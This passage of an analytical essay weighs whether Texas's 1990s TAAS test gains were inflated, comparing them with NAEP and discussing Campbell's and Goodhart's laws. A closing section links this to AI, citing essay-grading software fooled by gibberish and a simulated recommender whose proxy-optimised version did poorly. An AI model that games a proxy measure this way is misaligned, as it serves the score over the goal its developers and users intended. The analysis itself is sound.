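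This uncertainty also weakens the contrast between the two tests. On the TAAS, black and Hispanic fourth graders gained up to 0.18 more in reading than white students did. With a margin of 0.22, one pair of NAEP reading tests can't rule out a similar relative gain. Several results together give better evidence that black students weren't catching up. The paper also found no narrowing of the black-white gap on NAEP in math, and Linton and Kester later found an unchanged gap among eighth graders between 1996 and 2000. The gap in 1998 was also clearly much larger on NAEP than on the TAAS, although a ceiling on TAAS scores would account for some of the difference.

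### Texas beside other states

State tests usually show more progress than NAEP, so some of the difference in Texas was normal. The TAAS reading gain exceeded the NAEP gain by 0.09 standard deviations per two years for white students and by up to 0.17 for black and Hispanic students (half of the four-year differences). Across the states from 2009 to 2024, reardon and colleagues find an average difference of about 0.05 per two years. They also cite two earlier estimates of 0.08, one by Ho for 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other by Jacob for four states in the 1990s.

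The figure for white students in Texas is therefore close to what Jacob and Ho found elsewhere. The upper figure for black and Hispanic students is about twice as high. That would fit with schools drilling these students hardest, which they had reason to do when a school's rating depended on the group with the lowest pass rate. But halving the margins in the table gives about ±0.06 and ±0.09, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance.

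States also vary widely around the average. Even after Reardon and colleagues subtract the average difference from each state's trend, the adjusted trend typically misses the true NAEP trend by about 0.09 over two years, partly because of errors in linking one year's state test to the next. A difference of 0.17 in one two-year period would be high but not extremely unusual. Sustaining that rate for four years, as Texas did for at least one group, would be less common.

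A discrepancy that many states share could still reflect inflation, since many of them put pressure on schools to raise scores. The 2026 estimate doesn't separate inflation from real progress on material that NAEP leaves out. The 2026 paper notes that theories of inflation predict the largest differences in the early years of a new testing program, when schools are still learning what raises scores. The Texas comparison begins in 1994, the year the TAAS was fully in place. But teachers would also have been adjusting to the state's curriculum in those years, so real learning that NAEP didn't measure could have followed the same pattern.

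## Is Texas a good example of Campbell's law and Goodhart's law?

Writers on the two laws often mention school testing, but few of them use the RAND comparison. Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, spend 180 pages applying Campbell's law, mostly to American schools. They draw largely on hundreds of news stories and don't cite the RAND paper in their 115 notes. Their Texas examples include an administrator who gave low-scoring students false identification numbers and the Houston district's inaccurate dropout figures. News stories can prove that corruption happens but not how common it is, because newspapers rarely report that a school gave a test honestly. Nichols and Berliner found it remarkable that so few educators were cheating, given the pressure.

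The Harvard researcher Daniel Koretz uses the comparison. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that his book *Measuring Up* describes how minority students in Texas made large gains on the TAAS and much smaller ones on NAEP. At the event Cech covered, Koretz also pointed to Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Kentucky is the cleaner example because it had designed its test to measure much the same skills as NAEP. A difference in content is therefore less likely to explain the gap there than in Texas.

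Specialists in educational testing regularly cite the RAND paper, but more general writing on metrics tends to use looser examples. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) includes Texas in a list of states where teachers and principals altered students' scores. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) lists "teaching to the test" as a known problem with test scores.

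### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, a defender of standardized testing, thinks researchers have blamed the wrong cause for inflated scores. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax test security inflates scores, whatever the stakes. His evidence comes from the 1980s, when John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. School districts bought these tests off the shelf, gave them without outside supervision and could reuse the same questions for years. By Phelps's definition, all the tests Cannell studied had low stakes except an earlier Texas test. If anything, Phelps found more inflation where the stakes were low.

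The TAAS and NAEP differed in security as well as in stakes, because only NAEP used outsiders to give the test. The RAND comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the two. According to commentary in the Nonpartisan Education Review, which publishes Phelps's work, coaching has only a modest effect on scores in experiments.

Still, lax security is a poor explanation for most of what happened in Texas. If security is equally lax every year, it raises scores only once, so cheating would have had to keep spreading to produce the steady TAAS gains. Cheating also fits poorly with Jacob's finding that content and format explained the extra fourth-grade gain, because a teacher can give away answers to any kind of question. It may have mattered more in eighth grade, where content and format did not explain the extra gain.

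The dispute is partly about definitions. Phelps calls a test high-stakes only if laws or regulations attach important consequences to the scores, so a test doesn't qualify just because administrators inflate its scores to boast about them. Campbell was writing about any indicator that people use for decisions. Cannell's findings fit that broader description fairly well, because the administrators had a motive to inflate scores and weak security gave them the opportunity.

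In the Nonpartisan Education Review's *Campbell's Law is like Campbell's Soup*, Phelps calls the law a truism that applies just as much to classroom grades, since students can learn to please a teacher without learning the subject. This is a good reply to anyone who cites Campbell's law as a reason to abolish state tests, but a weak one to Klein and colleagues, who supported large-scale testing and were trying to find out how far one set of scores could be trusted.

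### Did the pressure make Texas schools worse?

Campbell's second claim was that pressure distorts the process being measured, in this case education. In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney looked at how older students did on other tests. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of students passing all three TAAS graduation tests rose by 20 percent. Over the same period, the share passing all three parts of the TASP, a college readiness test, fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. Texas's math scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, also fell relative to the nation's.

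These tests are weaker audits than NAEP because they don't cover a representative sample of students. If more weak students decide to apply to college, the results get worse even if the schools don't. The TASP pass rate fell by a third in three years. A change in who took the test, or in what counted as a pass, seems a more likely explanation for such a steep drop than a collapse in teaching.

Schools can distort results more directly by removing weak students from them. Deming and colleagues mention studies from Texas and elsewhere in which some schools did this by making students repeat ninth grade, classifying them as special education students or encouraging them to drop out.

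By a rough calculation, special education exemptions could explain only part of the rise in the tenth-grade math pass rate, from 58.4 percent in 1994 to 86.8 percent in 2000. If the state's 7.1 percent exemption rate in 2000 applied to tenth grade, and every exempt student would have failed, including them would have lowered the 2000 pass rate to about 81 percent. To produce the whole rise, schools would have had to remove about a third of the students, through exemptions or other means. Dropping out also can't explain the gains in fourth grade, where hardly anyone drops out.

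Removing students could seriously harm them even if it had little effect on the average. Deming and colleagues have the best evidence on this because they followed students to age 25. They compared successive year groups in the same high school as the state raised the pass rates needed for each rating, so a school with similar students could be safe one year and at risk of a Low-Performing rating the next. The table shows the effects on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam, compared with similar students in years when their school was under little pressure.

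| Outcome for low-scoring students | School at risk of a Low-Performing rating | School with a chance of a Recognized rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tenth-grade math | +4.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

In schools at risk of the lowest rating, low scorers improved by about 0.2 standard deviations on the math test, and the benefits lasted. Their rate of four-year college attendance rose by 1.9 percentage points, a large increase for a group in which only about one in ten attended. These schools taught more math and seem to have added staff, particularly for remedial classes. Once Deming and colleagues accounted for how much math each student took, the effects on degrees and earnings nearly disappeared, which suggests that the extra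 math was the main reason for them.

In schools that had a chance of a Recognized rating, low-scoring students became 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly placed in special education by tenth grade, compared with a usual rate of 2 percent. The scores of students who were placed there stopped counting toward the rating. These students also no longer had to meet the normal graduation requirements, so they took less math.

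Schools under both kinds of pressure were trying to raise a pass rate, but the easiest way to do it depended on the school's size and existing pass rate. Suppose 90 of 200 students pass and the school needs 50 percent. It can get 10 more students to pass, or it can remove 20 failing students from the count, which would be hard to hide. If 86 of 110 students pass and the target is 80 percent, the school only has to remove three failing students. The real schools differed in much the same way. Those at risk of the lowest rating had an average of 212 students in the year group, and 56 percent had passed eighth-grade math. Those near the higher rating had an average of 114 students, and 84 percent had passed.

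Reclassification can't explain all of the harm, however. These schools placed an extra 2.4 percent of students in special education, which could account for the full 1.8-point fall in college attendance only if three-quarters of those students would otherwise have gone to a four-year college. About a tenth of low scorers did. Either these schools also neglected their weak students in other ways, or the estimated losses are partly due to chance.

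The threat of a Low-Performing rating was the harsher kind of pressure, and it also did the most good. The damage a target does therefore depends both on the size of the stakes and on whether people can reach the target more easily by cheating the measure than by doing the work.

These results don't settle whether the gains in the RAND paper were real. Deming and colleagues studied high schools, while the TAAS and NAEP comparison covered fourth and eighth grades. Deming and colleagues also compared students whose schools were under more pressure with students whose schools were under less, because they had no data on students from before the state began rating schools.

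### Was drilling the basics worthless?

If teachers drilled students in routine math, they may still have taught them something valuable. Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question*, linked about a billion answers to TAAS questions from 1996 to 2002 with students' later earnings. For some questions on the 1996 eighth-grade test, students who answered correctly later earned about 10 percent more than those who didn't. For others, the difference was over 50 percent.

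Much of this difference arises because good students get more questions right. The researchers therefore estimated how well each answer predicted pay among students whose other answers were the same. Math questions predicted pay better than reading questions. Within math, the best predictors were questions that required following a procedure or using spatial skills, such as measuring an angle with a protractor. Questions about concepts, such as explaining why two fractions are equal, predicted pay less well. In reading, questions about finding the main idea were better predictors than questions about working out what a word meant.

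Some of the easiest skills to drill were also the ones most closely linked to higher pay, but this doesn't prove that drilling them raises pay. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that procedural skill may lead to more advanced math later, or may partly reflect persistence. If it reflects persistence, a teacher could drill a student until she gets the answer right without making her more persistent. The answer would then become a worse predictor of her pay, which is the kind of breakdown Goodhart described. The TAAS was also easy, with about 80 percent of answers correct, so we can't learn much from it about the value of advanced skills.

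The study also found that ordinary TAAS scores gave too little weight to some of the skills on which minority students were furthest behind, a problem unrelated to pressure. When the researchers gave more weight to the questions that best predicted pay, the gap between white and black students grew from about 0.55 standard deviations to 0.8, and the gap between white and Hispanic students grew from 0.38 to 0.55.

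### Which version of Goodhart's law fits?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail under pressure. Texas has something of each:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example from Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | Some top-rated schools probably had a lucky year |
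| Extremal | Scores reach a range where they no longer track the goal | Many students were close to the maximum TAAS score |
| Causal | An action changes the score without an equal change in the goal | Teachers concentrated on familiar types of question |
| Adversarial | People with different goals exploit the measure | Schools moved weak students into special education |

Luck can't explain the statewide gains, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across a whole state. The ceiling on scores can't explain them either, because it could only hide gains. That leaves the causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law, which overlap here because the state set the target and the schools decided how to meet it.

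In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, Texas is closer to a cobra effect than to Campbell's law. They use "Campbell's law" for one adversarial case, in which people exploit a measure for their own purposes. In a cobra effect, an authority changes people's goals by offering a reward. The name comes from a story that the British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest formula, a person's new goal is the old goal plus the authority's measure. Texas teachers still cared about education after the ratings arrived, which may be one reason the pressure sometimes led to real teaching.

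Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between the measure and the goal, but "collapse" is too strong a word for what happened in Texas. Among individual students in RAND's 20 schools, TAAS math scores still correlated at 0.46 with Stanford math scores. Students' TAAS answers also predicted their earnings years later.

Some mathematical versions of Goodhart's law leave out the most important part of the Texas case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

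measure = goal + error

They study what happens when someone picks the options that score highest on a measure. If the errors in the measure follow a bell curve, picking options with higher scores keeps improving the results. But if very large errors are common enough, the top scores come mostly from those errors, and being more selective can make the results worse. Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal.

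Nobody picked out the top students to produce the Texas averages, which covered high and low scorers alike. For an average, the equation becomes:

change in measure = change in goal + change in average error

If the errors keep the same distribution, the last term is zero and there is no score inflation. But if NAEP captured the true gain in reading, the TAAS gain of 0.31 for white fourth graders was a real gain of 0.13 plus a 0.18 increase in error. Under the same assumption, the error grew by as much as 0.34 for black and Hispanic students. That difference would narrow the TAAS gap by up to 0.16 without narrowing the real gap in reading. The error grew because people changed what they did, and a model that only selects among fixed errors can't represent that.

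Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal. For example, weaker students could have larger errors. They found a case in which pushing the measure higher drives the goal down to its minimum. But they too select from a fixed population, and they say they haven't considered people who deliberately exploit the measure.

Braganza's model is closer to Texas because competitors can change their practices to suit the measure. It represents the relationship between measure and goal as an angle. The cosine of that angle shows how much a practice aimed only at the measure helps the goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the practice does half as much for the goal as for the measure. Above 90 degrees the practice harms the goal. Extra math classes would be below 90 degrees, and unnecessary special education placements would be above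 it. The model's main limitation is that it uses one angle for a whole system, whereas Texas schools could choose between helpful and harmful ways of raising the same pass rate.

### The comparison with AI

Thomas and Uminsky compare school testing with AI because developers usually train an AI system to do better on a chosen number, which makes the measure a target from the start. In one of their examples, which involves both testing and AI, at least 22 US states were using software that graded essays on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish with many sophisticated words got good scores. The software lacks the broader understanding of good writing that a Texas teacher can use.

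El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who list education among the areas where Goodhart's law matters, simulated a program that recommends content to a user. Across many versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest score on the goal was 56,539. The measure underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the version with the best measure can give a poor result even when the measure and the goal are well correlated. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed deliberate manipulation and the auditing of AI models as subjects for future work.

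### Audit testing after the RAND paper

Klein and colleagues had recommended regular audit tests, but states had little reason to look for inflation in their own results. Koretz said at the 2008 event that officials had often turned away researchers who asked to study state tests. He wanted federal law to require independent evaluations.

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Bush signed as president in 2002, required states that accepted federal money for schools with poor students to take part in NAEP reading and math tests every two years in fourth and eighth grades. This let anyone make the RAND comparison for every state, and it allowed Reardon, Ho and Min to compare trends from 2009 to 2024.

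But the act based its penalties on the states' own tests, and a state faced no penalty if its gains didn't show up on NAEP. NAEP's statewide averages also couldn't reveal which schools had inflated scores.

Attaching penalties to NAEP would create a new problem by giving schools a reason to prepare for it. Braganza expects alternative measures to stay free of corruption only while they play a minor role in competition. It would be safer to investigate a mismatch between the two tests, for example by checking whether students can answer unfamiliar types of question.

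Nichols and Berliner, like Thomas and Uminsky, recommend using several measures instead of one. Texas already did this to some extent in its school ratings. Extra measures don't help much if schools can manipulate them too, as Houston did with its dropout figures.

An audit test could also miss the harm that Deming and colleagues found, because NAEP reports statewide averages and the students harmed were a small group in relatively successful schools. Their lower earnings took years to appear, but their move into special education was visible by tenth grade, and Texas could have looked for it in its own records.
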